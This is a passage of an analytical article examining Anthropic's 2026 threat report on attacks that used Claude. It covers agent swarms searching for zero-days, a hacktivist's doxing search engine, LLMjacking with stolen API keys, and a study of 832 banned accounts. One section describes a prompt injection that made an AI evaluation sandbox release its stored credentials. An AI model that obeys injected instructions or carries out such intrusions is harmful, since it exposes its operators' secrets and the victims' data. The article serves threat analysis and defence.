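According to Anthropic, one workflow, running continuously on network appliances, produced "more than a dozen possible zero day findings in a ...". Some may have been false alarms, flaws the maker already knew about, or flaws an attacker could use only in rare conditions. Anthropic does not say how many passed a lab test.

In the security product, the group found several previously unknown flaws and validated them in its lab, although Anthropic does not say that its own investigators reproduced them. The group also obtained working exploits for several families of appliances, but it is unclear how many of these exploits came from the dozen or more possible findings.

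For scale, Cary and Del Rosso reported that companies in the top tier of partners to the flaw database run by China's Ministry of State Security must employ at least twenty flaw researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year. At twelve possible flaws a month, or 144 a year, the workflow would meet that quota even if only a quarter of them were real. But the quota is a minimum, and companies may submit far more. The published month may also have been unusually good, and the pace would probably fall as the agents used up the easier flaws.

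It is also unclear whether the group used any of its zero-days successfully. Anthropic saw it try to exploit the same appliances at several government organisations, but does not say whether these attempts relied on the new flaws or whether any succeeded. The group broke in either through its automated exploitation or through weak or stolen passwords and exposed management pages, and Anthropic does not link any breach to a zero-day. Anthropic writes in the introduction to its cyber cases that AI's help throughout an attack is a more pronounced risk than developing exploits at scale.

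Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring for related activity. The group presumably still has its saved exploits, so the products' users remain exposed until the makers fix the flaws. Anthropic did not name the products or say whether it had warned their makers. It published indicators of compromise for the report's other main cyber cases, but not for GTG-10007.

Other hackers have also used AI to look for software flaws, which makes the foundry plausible but doesn't confirm what GTG-10007 found. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, describes state-linked hackers who posed as security experts and asked its Gemini model to look for flaws in router software. Some hackers experimented with a public add-on for Claude Code that contains more than 85,000 past cases from a Chinese platform for reporting flaws. Google also found a zero-day exploit that it believed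 criminals had developed with AI, though probably not with Gemini. The exploit bypassed the second login step of a popular administration tool, but the attacker still needed a valid password. Google helped the tool's maker deal with the flaw and may have prevented a mass attack.

### Thirteen agents on a schedule

The group ran its search for flaws in parallel with other lines of work, using shared tools and infrastructure. It also carried out reconnaissance of government networks in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia. Agents searched for systems exposed to the internet, checked them for known weaknesses and used the results to choose what to scan next. A lead agent often divided this work among many others. The same system also looked at more than a dozen companies inside China. Separately, the group developed and tested custom malware, about which Anthropic gives almost no detail.

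Thirteen more agents collected information from websites on a fixed schedule. They downloaded public material, including pages from American military and government sites, followed social media accounts, and got around websites' blocks on automated visitors. Another program then summarised and scored the results in the style of an intelligence report.

Anthropic cites these agents as an example of AI working with no human in the loop. That is accurate, but this was also the easiest part of the operation to run unsupervised. As with the Russian group's scheduled jobs, ordinary software could do much of the work, and the AI probably helped mainly by deciding what was relevant and summarising it. Misjudging an article made the group's results only slightly less accurate, while a mistake inside a victim's network could have exposed the whole intrusion.

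### What the stored memory did

A language model does not by itself retain information from earlier sessions, so an attack that lasts for weeks needs records outside the model. GTG-10007 saved its target lists, stolen credentials, progress and standing instructions, and gave them to Claude when it resumed work.

GTG-1002 had resumed its attacks from Claude's notes in the same way in 2025, and Google saw a suspected Chinese actor use a memory system in an operation against a Japanese technology company. GTG-10007's memory also shaped its later work, because each reconnaissance sweep added targets for the next one and the agents looking for flaws could draw on what they had learned before. But if Claude wrongly recorded that a password worked, later sessions might build on the error until somebody tested the password.

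### About fifty targets and a contradiction about victims

The group targeted roughly fifty organisations in fields including education, energy, healthcare, finance and government. Anthropic describes breaches at only three. The group took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education technology company. At a retail company, it reached internal machines and showed that it could change live systems. It also retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. Anthropic gives no total, so there may have been other breaches.

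The third of these involves a Southeast Asian government agency, which is hard to reconcile with a later passage where Anthropic writes that the group "concentrated hands-on efforts exclusively on domestic China victims".

One possible explanation is that "hands-on" refers to work in which a human operator took part, and that AI workflows retrieved the foreign records by themselves. The same sentence supports this reading, because it contrasts the hands-on efforts with AI workflows that targeted organisations around the world. But agents would then have taken citizens' data from a foreign government without an operator's close involvement, and Anthropic does not highlight such a finding, though it would have had every reason to.

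The group may instead have obtained the records without entering the agency's internal network, for example through a public website that exposed more than it should have. Anthropic's wording allows for this. It writes that the group "compromised" the education company and "gained access" to the retailer's systems, but only that it "targeted" the agency and retrieved records.

The passage may also be loosely worded. "Concentrated" suggests most of the effort and "exclusively" suggests all of it, so the passage may mean that nearly all the hands-on victims were Chinese. The published details don't show whether this reading is correct.

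The answer affects how well the word "espionage" fits. If the passage is right about hands-on work, the education company and the retailer were probably Chinese, although Anthropic does not give their locations. Breaking into them would look more like crime or practice than foreign spying. The state could still have had a role, because China's Ministry of Public Security also hacks targets inside the country, as Cary and Del Rosso note. Of the breaches described, only the theft from the Southeast Asian agency clearly resembles foreign espionage, and its circumstances are the least clear.

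### Compared with the Chinese campaign of 2025

GTG-10007's ongoing search for unknown flaws is new among Anthropic's published cases. Claude also found weaknesses for GTG-1002, but in the systems of organisations that people had already chosen, and Anthropic noted that group's "minimal reliance on proprietary tools or advanced exploit development". GTG-10007 studied the products themselves before choosing whom to attack with the results. A zero-day in a widely used firewall could work against many of its owners, while a weakness in one company's server usually helps an attacker get into that company.

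The people were also different. They were undergraduates doing work comparable to that of state hackers, which fits Anthropic's claim that sophistication no longer identifies an attacker. But these students were not beginners. At least one had worked at a security company and was a candidate for a professional hacking job, and the group knew enough to set up a lab and connect Claude to specialist tools. The case is better evidence that AI can help trained people do advanced research early in their careers than that it lets untrained people do it. China has many potential recruits of this kind. SentinelOne counted more than 150 different hacking competitions launched there since 2017.

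## September 2026: two small operations and the theft of AI access

Anthropic banned the Chinese students' group's accounts. Bans are less suited to two other attackers in the September 2026 report. GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist, ran a month-long campaign against political organisations using only API keys stolen from paying customers. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal operation, started with its own keys and switched to a victim's keys after stealing them.

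### A hacktivist with 42 targets

In spring 2026, the hacktivist GTG-50029 attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks, along with the software companies that serve them. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the hacktivist broke into at least 14.

Anthropic did not name the political movement behind these organisations or, as Martin noted, describe the hacktivist's motives. Euronews' *L'IA d'Anthropic utilisée pour pirater plusieurs organisations d'extrême droite françaises* (2026), however, identified the victims as French far-right organisations. Paquette (2026), in *Comment un hacker a constitué un gigantesque fichier de sympathisants d'extrême droite*, listed members of a far-right party and of a training institute, regulars of a discussion forum and subscribers to the magazine Frontières. The name of the hacktivist's main tool supports this identification,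 because it begins with "faf", French slang for a far-right activist. Loupia (2026), in *Un hacker français a utilisé Claude pour pirater des dizaines d'organisations*, linked all of the roughly forty targets to the far right, which is probably an overstatement, since the software suppliers among them may have customers of any politics.

The hacktivist entered at least four websites through a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress, which gave them an administrator's account without a password. Claude helped develop and debug the exploit, and the hacktivist tested it in a lab. Anthropic doesn't say which of them found the flaw. It linked none of GTG-10007's break-ins to a newly found flaw, so this is the better-documented example of an AI-assisted exploit working against real victims. The flaw was new, although of a familiar type, which fits poorly with Riley's (2026)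 summary in *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns* that none of the intrusions relied on a novel technique.

At a platform for managing political campaigns, the hacktivist's agents used an exposed search function to copy about 140,000 records, including users' political opinions. At another victim, the hacktivist installed a backdoor, captured passwords as people entered them, and tampered with the backups so that restoring them would infect the site again. The hacktivist also planted a script on a media outlet's website. The script collected technical details from thousands of visitors' browsers while the hacktivist looked for editorial staff among the visitors.

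Anthropic estimates that the hacktivist took 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases, including records of party donors and members. They also took a mailbox of 15,000 messages, payment data and student applications, some from minors.

### Looking people up by name

The hacktivist used Claude to build a doxing search engine and loaded it with tens of millions of rows of data. Much of the data came from earlier leaks by other people, including national health identifiers and data from breaches of the justice system. The hacktivist added data they had stolen themselves and put the search engine on the dark web, where visitors could search by name for people affiliated with the political movement.

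Besides searching text, the software converted phone numbers and national identity numbers to a standard form so that it could match records from different leaks. Suppose a political party's stolen membership list has only names and phone numbers. If a member's number also appears next to a home address in an old leak from a shop, the search engine can show the person's politics and address together. Someone could then find a party member at home, which neither leak would have made possible alone. European data protection law gives political opinions and health data special protection because exposing them can do this kind of harm.

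Anthropic calls this one of the clearest cases it has seen of AI-assisted programming used for "a mass attack on privacy", and stresses that one person created the entire platform. Breaking into organisations, cleaning up data and running a search service take different skills, and the cleaning takes more labour with every leak added because each has its own format. Exposing so many people would once have required a team, but one person could do it with Claude doing much of the work.

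The case is good evidence that one person can now do this much, but weaker evidence that they could not have done it before. Anthropic doesn't report how long the platform took to build or how well the hacktivist could program without Claude. Another suspected ShinyHunters affiliate, frkoo, also put several French leaks into a searchable service, and Anthropic found no connection between the two cases. The advance over Anthropic's first report is clearer. The novice in that March 2025 report was also building a doxing toolkit with Claude, but the report described only the software, while the hacktivist's search engine was online and full of real people's data.

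The hacktivist exposed far fewer people for their politics than the tens of millions of rows might suggest. Paquette puts the number of people linked to the party or the magazine in the thousands. Most of the other rows were probably there for cross-referencing. Anthropic does not report how many searches visitors made or whether anyone was harassed as a result.

Anthropic describes the hacktivist as a single actor, but Paquette leaves open whether it was one hacker or a team. Paquette also reports that the campaign used at least one Chinese AI model as well as Claude, so Anthropic saw only part of the work. The stolen keys make it harder to count attackers, because the requests reached Anthropic under the names of unrelated customers. Anthropic has not explained how it worked out which requests belonged together.

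### From hotel bookings to AI companies

GTG-50020 had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial technology platforms. It took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it, either from the victim or from buyers on criminal forums. The lower figure is three times the $500,000 at the top of GTG-2002's usual range in 2025. Anthropic does not report any payment or say how many people worked in the operation.

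The group then used the same methods against the AI industry. It started with an AI vendor that ran an automated evaluation sandbox, an isolated environment for testing. GTG-50020 inserted malicious instructions that caused the sandbox to release the credentials it held, including API keys for several AI providers. This looks like prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in material that an AI model has been asked to process. The model receives both its instructions and the material as text, so it can mistake the hidden commands for instructions.

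GTG-50020's system automatically switched to the stolen keys, so the vendor was then paying for the continuing attack on itself and for attacks on unrelated organisations.

In a follow-on campaign, the group attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. It had found one method that worked and repeated it with small changes, so the pace reflects how easily the group could reuse a method more than how quickly it could find new ones. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the attacks succeeded. For some of its work, the group used a publicly available attack framework whose agents tested and exploited live web applications without supervision. In other work, a person set the scope for each target before the agents began.

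The group's stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen routes, and Anthropic says all of them failed. Anthropic does not name the model or explain why the group wanted it. An unreleased model might be more capable than public ones, and access to it would probably sell for a lot. Attacking other AI companies made sense because outside evaluators and trusted partners sometimes get access to a model before the public does. Anthropic says other groups have also sought restricted models through vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes.

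### Resale, free computing and cover

Anthropic names three things that criminals gain from stolen AI credentials, which it calls loot, compute and cover.

"Loot" means they can sell the credentials. Brokers supply them to resellers, who offer cheap AI access and replace each key when it stops working. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) describes a service called Jet Night that sells an unlimited plan for about $60 a month. Google believes the service runs on stolen keys.

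"Compute" means the attacker's agents run at someone else's expense. This matters more for agents than for chatbots, because many agents running in parallel for hours can run up a large bill. Google Cloud's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) puts the cost to victims in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. According to David, Google found victims with more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in one day, and some whose losses reached $1 million before the access ended. These bills don't show how much of the use was for hacking, since a reseller's customers may be using the access to write ordinary software.

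*Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives a more direct example from the security company Bitsight. A seller on a criminal forum offers an automated hacking tool whose buyers enter stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys, set a budget and supply a list of targets. The seller claims 1,072 findings on 199 machines, a claim Bitsight could not verify. The advertisement is still good evidence that criminals see a market for attacks paid for with stolen keys.

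"Cover" means the attack appears to come from the credential's legitimate owner. GTG-50029 built a scanner that searched published software packages for exposed keys and checked which ones worked. Another part of the system spread the hacktivist's requests across those keys, where they mixed with the owners' normal traffic.

The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates gained the same advantages from keys they found during intrusions. They used one stolen key for about three weeks, both for further attacks and for work on frkoo's card shop.

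The keys in these cases came from customers, who had exposed them by accident or had them stolen in break-ins. Anthropic says neither GTG-50020 nor the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates compromised its own systems.

Criminals were stealing AI access before Anthropic published its first threat report. Sysdig, a cloud security company, dates the first documented cases of "LLMjacking", the unauthorised use of someone else's AI service, to mid-2024. Techzine's *first large scale llmjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a campaign that Pillar Security discovered in December 2025 and January 2026, in which linked criminals found exposed AI systems, tested them and sold access. Pillar's decoy systems recorded 35,000 attack sessions, an average of 972 a day. The thieves in Anthropic's cases also used the access for their own break-ins.

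### A reseller that robbed its customers

GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, pretended to be a discount seller of Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different AI model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers. Customers who already had a Claude account could therefore lose control of it.

After such an attack, a new key may not be safe until the victim removes the malware. In a similar scheme that Anthropic describes, the malware stayed on the victim's device. When Anthropic or the victim reset a credential, the malware collected the new one and sent it to the attacker.

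### What happens when the account belongs to a victim

In the Chinese espionage case of 2025, Anthropic shut down the group's access to Claude over ten days (Euronews, 2025). Banning an attacker's own account harms only the attacker. But if the attacker is using a stolen key, a ban can cut off a legitimate company and any product it has built on Claude, while the attacker moves to another key.

Attackers can replace banned accounts too, but stolen keys may cost them less. In its chapter on copying Claude's abilities, Anthropic says Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts and quickly moved to a second pool when Anthropic banned them. Each account needed an email address and a means of payment. GTG-50029's scanner could find working keys that came with both.

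Anthropic wrote that it "disrupted" the activity in each case. It mentions bans for the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates and GTG-10007, but not for GTG-50029, GTG-50020 or GTG-50021, although The Next Web reported that it banned the accounts "in each instance". Anthropic does not say whether it revoked stolen keys or warned their owners in those three cases.

In August 2026, malware took over Claude users' logged-in sessions and ran up charges, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Infostealer Malware Hijacks Anthropic Claude AI Sessions, Causing Financial Harm* (2026). Anthropic revoked access, removed payment methods and refunded the users. These steps protect the customer but do little to stop an attacker who has a supply of other people's keys.

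Identity checks have a similar weakness. Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of abuse, such as resale, and it bans those who fail. But the legitimate owner of a stolen key would pass, and the thief could keep using the key unless someone replaced it. GTG-50020 also had tools to get through automated identity checks at exchanges and marketplaces, and ran fake verification pages that captured real people's documents and sessions. Anthropic does not say the group used these methods to open Claude accounts.

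Anthropic's classifiers are more useful here because they examine the requests, whoever owns the account. A stolen key can make an attack easier to notice. If a key has only served a shop's chatbot, a sudden series of network scans should stand out, and the owner may see the higher bill. Attackers can weaken both signals by spreading their work across many keys and limiting what they spend on each. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one key for three weeks, so neither signal always works quickly.

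To prevent some of this, Anthropic advises customers to protect AI keys as carefully as the other credentials for their live systems, and to buy access only through authorised channels. But some attackers are moving to models that need no key from an AI company. Pogorelec reports that mentions of open-weight models, which anyone can download, rose sharply on criminal forums between February and August 2026. Criminals can run these models on rented servers, where Anthropic cannot see the requests or cut off access.

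## What changed from 2025 to 2026 in autonomy, scale, targets and attackers

Anthropic concluded from the hacking cases in its September 2026 report that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers and that AI is working more autonomously. It had said much the same in 2025. That August, it wrote that assumptions linking an attacker's skill to the complexity of an attack "no longer hold", and in November it predicted that the Chinese spies' techniques would spread. The 2026 cases are therefore most useful as a check on these earlier claims.

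The table compares the main cases. Almost no victim has spoken publicly, so a "confirmed" breach is one that Anthropic reported as fact. Where Anthropic gave no total, the figure is the number of breaches it described.

| Report | Attacker | Targets tried | Breaches confirmed | What the AI did | What humans kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Two toolmakers, one skilled and one a novice | Security cameras; none known for the novice | None | Wrote and improved tools | Any actual attack |
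| August 2025 | GTG-2002, a lone extortionist | At least 17 "potentially" affected | No count published | Scanned, moved through networks, sorted stolen data, wrote ransom notes | The goal, the preferred methods, orders along the way |
| August 2025 | Chinese-linked actor attacking Vietnam | No count published | None confirmed, several apparent | Gave advice and wrote code for 12 of 14 ATT&CK tactics | Running the operation |
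| November 2025 | GTG-1002, Chinese state-sponsored spies | About 30 | Up to 4 | 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work | Choosing targets, approving break-ins, choosing the data to keep |
| September 2026 | GTG-50014, suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | No count published | About 9, including two suppliers with roughly 200 and thousands of affected customers | Explored networks and extracted data; "nearly all of the work" in one case | Goals, extortion, sales |
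| September 2026 | GTG-20006, Russian-linked spies | More than 20 | About 14 | Ran commands, rebuilt detected malware, prepared phishing | Each targeting decision |
| September 2026 | GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking group including students | About 50 | 3, one of them unclear | Searched for flaws, scouted networks, collected documents | Steering the break-ins, using the results |
| September 2026 | GTG-50029, a hacktivist | 42 | At least 14 | Helped write an exploit, scouted, extracted data, built a doxing engine | Choosing targets, publishing the data |
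| September 2026 | GTG-50020, Russian-speaking criminals | About 30 AI companies in one campaign; no total | At least 2 | Tested and exploited web applications, partly unsupervised | Scope of some attacks, extortion |

### How much more the AI did alone

The 2025 figure of 80 to 90 percent for the AI's share of GTG-1002's work covers a whole campaign, while the 2026 phrase "nearly all of the work" covers a single supplier breach at most. If "nearly all" means 95 percent, the AI's share rose by 5 to 15 percentage points, but if it means 90 percent, the share only matched the top of the 2025 range.

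This share can't rise much further. A more useful measure would be how long agents worked between human decisions. Anthropic published these figures for two parts of GTG-1002's operation but nothing comparable for 2026.

Anthropic says the 2026 cases varied widely in autonomy. At the low end, attackers talked to Claude as they would to an engineer, and it helped them write malware, phishing kits and surveillance tools. In the middle, Claude ran commands in victims' networks, collected passwords and copied data, while a person chose each target. GTG-20006 worked this way. At the high end, where Anthropic places GTG-50014, GTG-50020 and GTG-50029, groups of agents worked on several victims at once for hours or days with little supervision, scouting targets, breaking in and stealing data.

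The 2025 cases already covered most of this range. The March toolmakers were at the low end, GTG-2002 was in the middle, and GTG-1002, where Claude kept track of its work over several days, was near the top. The number of published cases near the top has grown from one to three. Anthropic also says that AI carried out or coordinated the attack in a majority of the 2026 operations, whereas Claude worked inside victims' networks in only one of the ten case studies from August 2025. But Anthropic chose the 2026 cases because they were notable and novel, which would raise this proportion even if attackers in general had not changed.

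One attacker can also use several levels of autonomy. GTG-50020 had one workflow in which a person set the scope for each target and another in which agents attacked without supervision. GTG-20006 chose its targets by hand but let scheduled jobs renew its stolen access. The clearest additions since 2025 are in preparing and maintaining attacks, such as agents that rebuild detected malware or search for software flaws around the clock. The attacker loses little if either task fails, so a person has less reason to check each step.

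One of Anthropic's two caveats is that humans kept "the decisions that matter most to them", including choosing targets, making money from the results and reviewing them. This fits poorly with its August 2025 statement that AI was making "both strategic and tactical decisions about targeting, exploitation, and monetization". Claude had worked out ransom amounts for GTG-2002, and Anthropic describes nothing similar in the 2026 extortion cases. The published cases therefore show less autonomy on the business side of the crime in 2026 than in 2025. The most likely reason is that Anthropic overstated Claude's independence in August 2025, since by November it was describing the same operation as directed by humans.

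The other caveat is that a rise in autonomy, even if proven, would not show that attacks had become more harmful. Anthropic writes that several of the most serious compromises in the report came from operations "where a human directed every step". It doesn't identify them, but the Russian-linked group's theft of more than 300,000 national identity records is a plausible candidate, because the operators directed Claude in that group's intrusions. The harm from a breach depends heavily on what the victim holds, so even a fully autonomous agent does little damage in a network with nothing valuable in it.

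Anthropic also argues that autonomy makes "previously marginal targets" worthwhile by lowering the cost of an attack. Shao made the same argument in Fortune, and the same objection applies, because most victims Anthropic describes were attractive targets before AI agents existed.

### Why the victim counts don't form a growth curve

Suppose an attacker tries to enter 40 organisations and gets into 10. One of the 10 is a software supplier, and the attacker copies data belonging to 200 of its customers. A report could accurately describe this operation as 10 organisations entered, 40 targeted or 210 affected. If the attacker ran the same operation three times and the reports used these figures in turn, a graph would show 21-fold growth even though the operations were identical.

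Anthropic's best-known figures also measure different things. GTG-2002 "potentially" affected 17 organisations, GTG-1002 had about 30 targets, and GTG-50029 had 42. The 200 organisations in the ShinyHunters case were customers of one supplier. The number of organisations that the attackers entered shows no upward trend: at most 17 for GTG-2002 (if no others were affected), up to 4 for GTG-1002, at least 14 for GTG-50029, and 1 in the ShinyHunters case.

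The attack rates of GTG-50020 in 2026 and GTG-2002 in 2025 are hard to compare because the reports count different things over different periods. GTG-50020 attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, or 7.5 a day. GTG-2002, an extortionist, had 17 organisations as possible victims in a month, or about 0.6 a day. The 2026 rate is some thirteen times higher, but it counts attempts rather than possible victims. GTG-2002 also scanned thousands of VPN gateways, and if each scan counted as an attempt, its rate would easily be the higher of the two.

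Success rates are hard to compare, even for the two cases with figures for both targets and breaches. GTG-50029, a hacktivist, got into a third of the targets, and GTG-1002, a group of Chinese spies, got into 13 percent at most. The difference may have nothing to do with AI, because the hacktivist attacked political organisations, some of which ran their websites on ordinary WordPress software, while the spies went after large technology companies and banks, and Anthropic interrupted them within weeks.

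The fairest comparison is probably between GTG-2002 and GTG-50029, since each seems to have been one person attacking many separate organisations. GTG-50029, a hacktivist, entered at least 14 in a month. GTG-2002 affected 17, but accounts differ on whether that took one month or three. GTG-50029 was about as fast as GTG-2002 if the earlier campaign lasted one month, and about two and a half times as fast if it lasted three, or more if some of the 17 were never breached. The published figures are therefore consistent with anything from no growth to a severalfold increase in what one person can do.

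In its closing remarks, Anthropic says the numbers in its report show the change, citing break-ins that took two or three hours and single attackers who dealt with "dozens of victims" at once. The case studies include a cloud takeover that took roughly three hours and a data theft that took "only hours". The most break-ins attributed to one person in these cases is 14, so "dozens" fits only if it includes organisations that the attackers targeted but did not breach, or customers of a breached supplier.

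### Suppliers and AI companies as targets

Government bodies and technology companies were among the targets in both years. Some differences in the targets reflect who the attackers were. A hacktivist opposed to a political movement attacks its parties and magazines, and spies working in Russia's interest want Ukrainian email and drone designs. These targets appeared in 2026 because Anthropic caught different people, and AI may have had nothing to do with the change.

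Attacks through suppliers are harder to explain this way, because the attackers had very different aims. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates took customers' data from two software companies. The Russian-linked spies reached hotel guests through Wi-Fi vendors, the hacktivist took records from a platform for managing political campaigns, and GTG-50020 attacked AI vendors hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic described no attack of this kind in its main cases of 2025. But criminals were already attacking suppliers that year, as the Salesloft Drift thefts showed, so Anthropic's later cases may reflect an existing trend.

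AI companies and their customers' keys are the other new targets. In the main 2025 cases, attackers used Claude only as a tool. In 2026, three of the five main attackers used stolen keys to pay for their attacks, and one made AI companies its main target. This change is more directly connected to AI, because agents' long runs make stolen access so valuable.

### Whether the method reached every class of attacker

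According to Anthropic, the operating model it documented in November 2025 has "proliferated across every class of actors we investigated". In that model, a framework directs AI agents through a chain of attack steps, and people step in at a few decision points. The cyber chapter covers three classes of attacker: suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals seeking money, and politically motivated individuals.

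The claim is true in the sense that each class has at least one good example. In the state class, GTG-10007 had a lead agent that divided work among many others, though it belongs there only if one accepts Anthropic's description of the group as an espionage operation. GTG-20006's automated workflows would also partly qualify. GTG-50014 and GTG-50020 are the criminal examples, and GTG-50029 is the only member of the politically motivated class. These examples don't show how common the method is within any class.

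Two of the three classes of attacker had also come close to working this way in 2025. Anthropic identified GTG-2002, a criminal, in June of that year and noticed the Chinese spies in September. Hacktivists are the only new class, and one example doesn't show that the method has spread among them.

Anthropic also writes that the operators come from "a widening set of countries", but the list is hardly wider than in 2025. The 2025 reports already covered attackers from China, North Korea and Britain, and several Russian speakers. The hacking cases of 2026 involve Chinese, Russian, Ukrainian and French speakers. The French speakers are an addition, but none of the cases involves North Korea.

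The evidence that AI enables unskilled attackers is weaker in 2026 than it was in 2025. Anthropic's best-documented unskilled attackers are still the novice of March 2025 and the British ransomware seller of August 2025. Of the 2026 attackers, the Chinese students had professional training, the Russian-linked spies were probably experienced, and frkoo, though careless, ran a large system for collecting credentials. Anthropic writes that AI turns "low-level" hacktivists into advanced threats, but it does not report how well GTG-50029 could hack without Claude. The 2026 cases show small groups doing a great deal of work, but Anthropic does not show that any of them were beginners.

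Public attack frameworks make it plausible that more attackers will use the method. Anthropic says GTG-50020 and GTG-50029 used frameworks like PentAGI, a free program for automated security testing. Help Net Security's *PentAGI* explains that an orchestrator agent receives a goal and coordinates three specialist agents. A researcher gathers information and looks up known weaknesses, a developer plans the attack, and an executor runs the commands. GTG-1002's operators had to build such a framework themselves, but an attacker who downloads PentAGI can skip much of that work.

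However, Cyber Security News' *PentAGI* dates the program's release to early 2025, months before Anthropic noticed the Chinese campaign, so the later attackers did not need to learn the method from the spies or from Anthropic's report about them. Different attackers may have adopted an approach that was already public, perhaps because newer models made it work better. The evidence fits this explanation and the one suggested by "proliferated", that the method spread from a state group, equally well.

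The best outside evidence that the method has spread comes from after the period Anthropic covered. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency largely blamed the wide availability of such frameworks, used with cheap open models or illegal resellers of AI access. It named PentAGI among them but said that attention was now mainly on another, Artex. The FBI had warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using Artex. This supports Anthropic's claim about different classes of attacker, although the passages Martin quotes contain no figures from the agency. The agency also said the current frameworks were noisy and so easy to detect.

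Three weeks earlier, British officials were more cautious about a related trend, the exploitation of software flaws. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that suppliers were finding far more flaws in their software but that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise correspondingly. Attackers can use AI more often without exploiting more flaws, for instance by using it with stolen passwords.

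### The 832 banned accounts

Only one of Anthropic's publications covers enough attackers for counts to be meaningful. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, a period that overlaps with the September report's by about four months. Anthropic summarised what each account's user had done, and the researchers matched the techniques in those summaries to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. They recorded 13,873 observations of 482 techniques, spanning all 14 of the catalogue's tactics.

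Most of these people used AI to prepare attacks. The researchers found 574 accounts (69 percent) developing offensive capabilities, and 560 of those were writing malware. Nearly 65 percent used AI to disguise files or code, and about 55 percent used it to weaken a victim's defences. Only 54 accounts (6.5 percent) used it to move through a victim's network. Several of the main attackers in the September 2026 report had Claude do this kind of work, which was unusual, at least until March 2026, even among people Anthropic had banned for hacking.

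Eighty percent of the accounts misused Claude Code, so using an agent was common. Claude Code users were no riskier on average than those using only the chatbot or the API.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of the threat the user poses, how much the model contributed to the harm the user wanted, and the observed or potential impact. They added these parts because multiplying them would give zero whenever one part was zero, so someone who had built working malware but had no known victim would appear harmless. The score measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack would succeed.

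The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33.5 percent in the first six months to 56.1 percent in the second. This is the strongest statistical evidence that misuse became more serious, but the behaviour behind the scores changed much less. The median account used AI for 16 techniques in both halves of the year. Use for finding accounts inside a network rose by 8.9 percent and for automated data theft by 6.2 percent, while use for developing capabilities fell by 12 percent and for phishing by 8.6 percent. The researchers call this "a subtle directional shift", and they found that the concentration on early stages stayed stable all year.

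A small shift in behaviour can still move many accounts over a threshold if their scores were just below it. Guru and colleagues report an average score of 46.8 for the whole year but not for each half, so readers cannot tell whether typical scores rose by two points or by twenty.

Better detection could also produce the whole increase in the higher-risk share, even if the attackers stayed the same. In a hypothetical example, each half of the year has 500 higher-risk and 500 lower-risk attackers. In the first half, Anthropic catches 100 of the higher-risk attackers and 200 of the others, so a third of the banned accounts are higher-risk. It then builds a filter for attacks inside networks and catches 250 of the higher-risk attackers in the second half, but still 200 of the others, so the higher-risk share rises to 56 percent.

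This explanation requires Anthropic to have become about two and a half times better at catching higher-risk attackers relative to other attackers, which is a large improvement but not an absurd one. Anthropic began work on a filter for the kind of extortion GTG-2002 carried out around August 2025, and improved its cyber filters after finding GTG-1002 that autumn, so the changes came around the middle of the study or later. The risk score is also partly based on the filters' output, so a better filter could raise the score for the same behaviour.

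Guru and colleagues accept that improved detection may have contributed, but also point to a growing number of people asking for help inside networks. They published only shares of a selected group, not a count for each half. Anthropic could separate the two explanations by applying its current filters to the activity it recorded in early 2025 and publishing totals for all banned accounts.

The company also used the data to argue that technique counts no longer indicate an attacker's skill. The least skilled users had AI help with about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled with about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). This small gap fits the idea that AI supplies knowledge beginners lack. But the count includes only techniques people used Claude for. An expert who already knows how to crack passwords doesn't need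 to ask, so the most skilled users may be able to use far more than 20 techniques. Anthropic has no equivalent figures from before AI, so it can't show that the gap used to be larger.

Using AI to move through a network was the best single marker of a high-risk account. The 54 accounts that did so had an average score of 56.4, nearly ten points above the overall average, partly because Guru and colleagues gave such activities the highest weight in the scoring.

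### Familiar techniques and new flaws

Anthropic writes that no operation in the September report depended on an "entirely novel technique". The same report describes a group that found several previously unknown flaws in a security product, and a hacktivist who got into at least four websites through an undocumented flaw in WordPress.

Both can be true if a technique is a type of attack and a flaw is one opportunity to use it, since an attacker can use a known technique to exploit a new flaw. The word "depended" also matters, because Anthropic does not connect any of GTG-10007's break-ins to the group's new flaws, and GTG-50029 may have entered as many as ten of its 14 victims by other means.

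The usual advice for familiar attacks, to install updates and protect passwords, would not have helped the owners of those four websites, because nobody had documented the flaw and the exploit needed no password. Anthropic's statement is accurate about the report as a whole but more reassuring than some of its cases justify, and it could quickly become outdated if groups like GTG-10007 start using what they find.

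The 832-account study better describes what is new, which is the AI's ability to connect familiar attack steps. Every observation in the study fitted an existing entry in the ATT&CK catalogue, but Guru and colleagues found no entry for the behaviour that set the most dangerous users apart, such as having an AI run a whole attack or change course without a human decision. The British agency likewise told organisations that the weaknesses attackers were exploiting with AI frameworks were not new, and that good basic security would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

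### From banning accounts to holding back models

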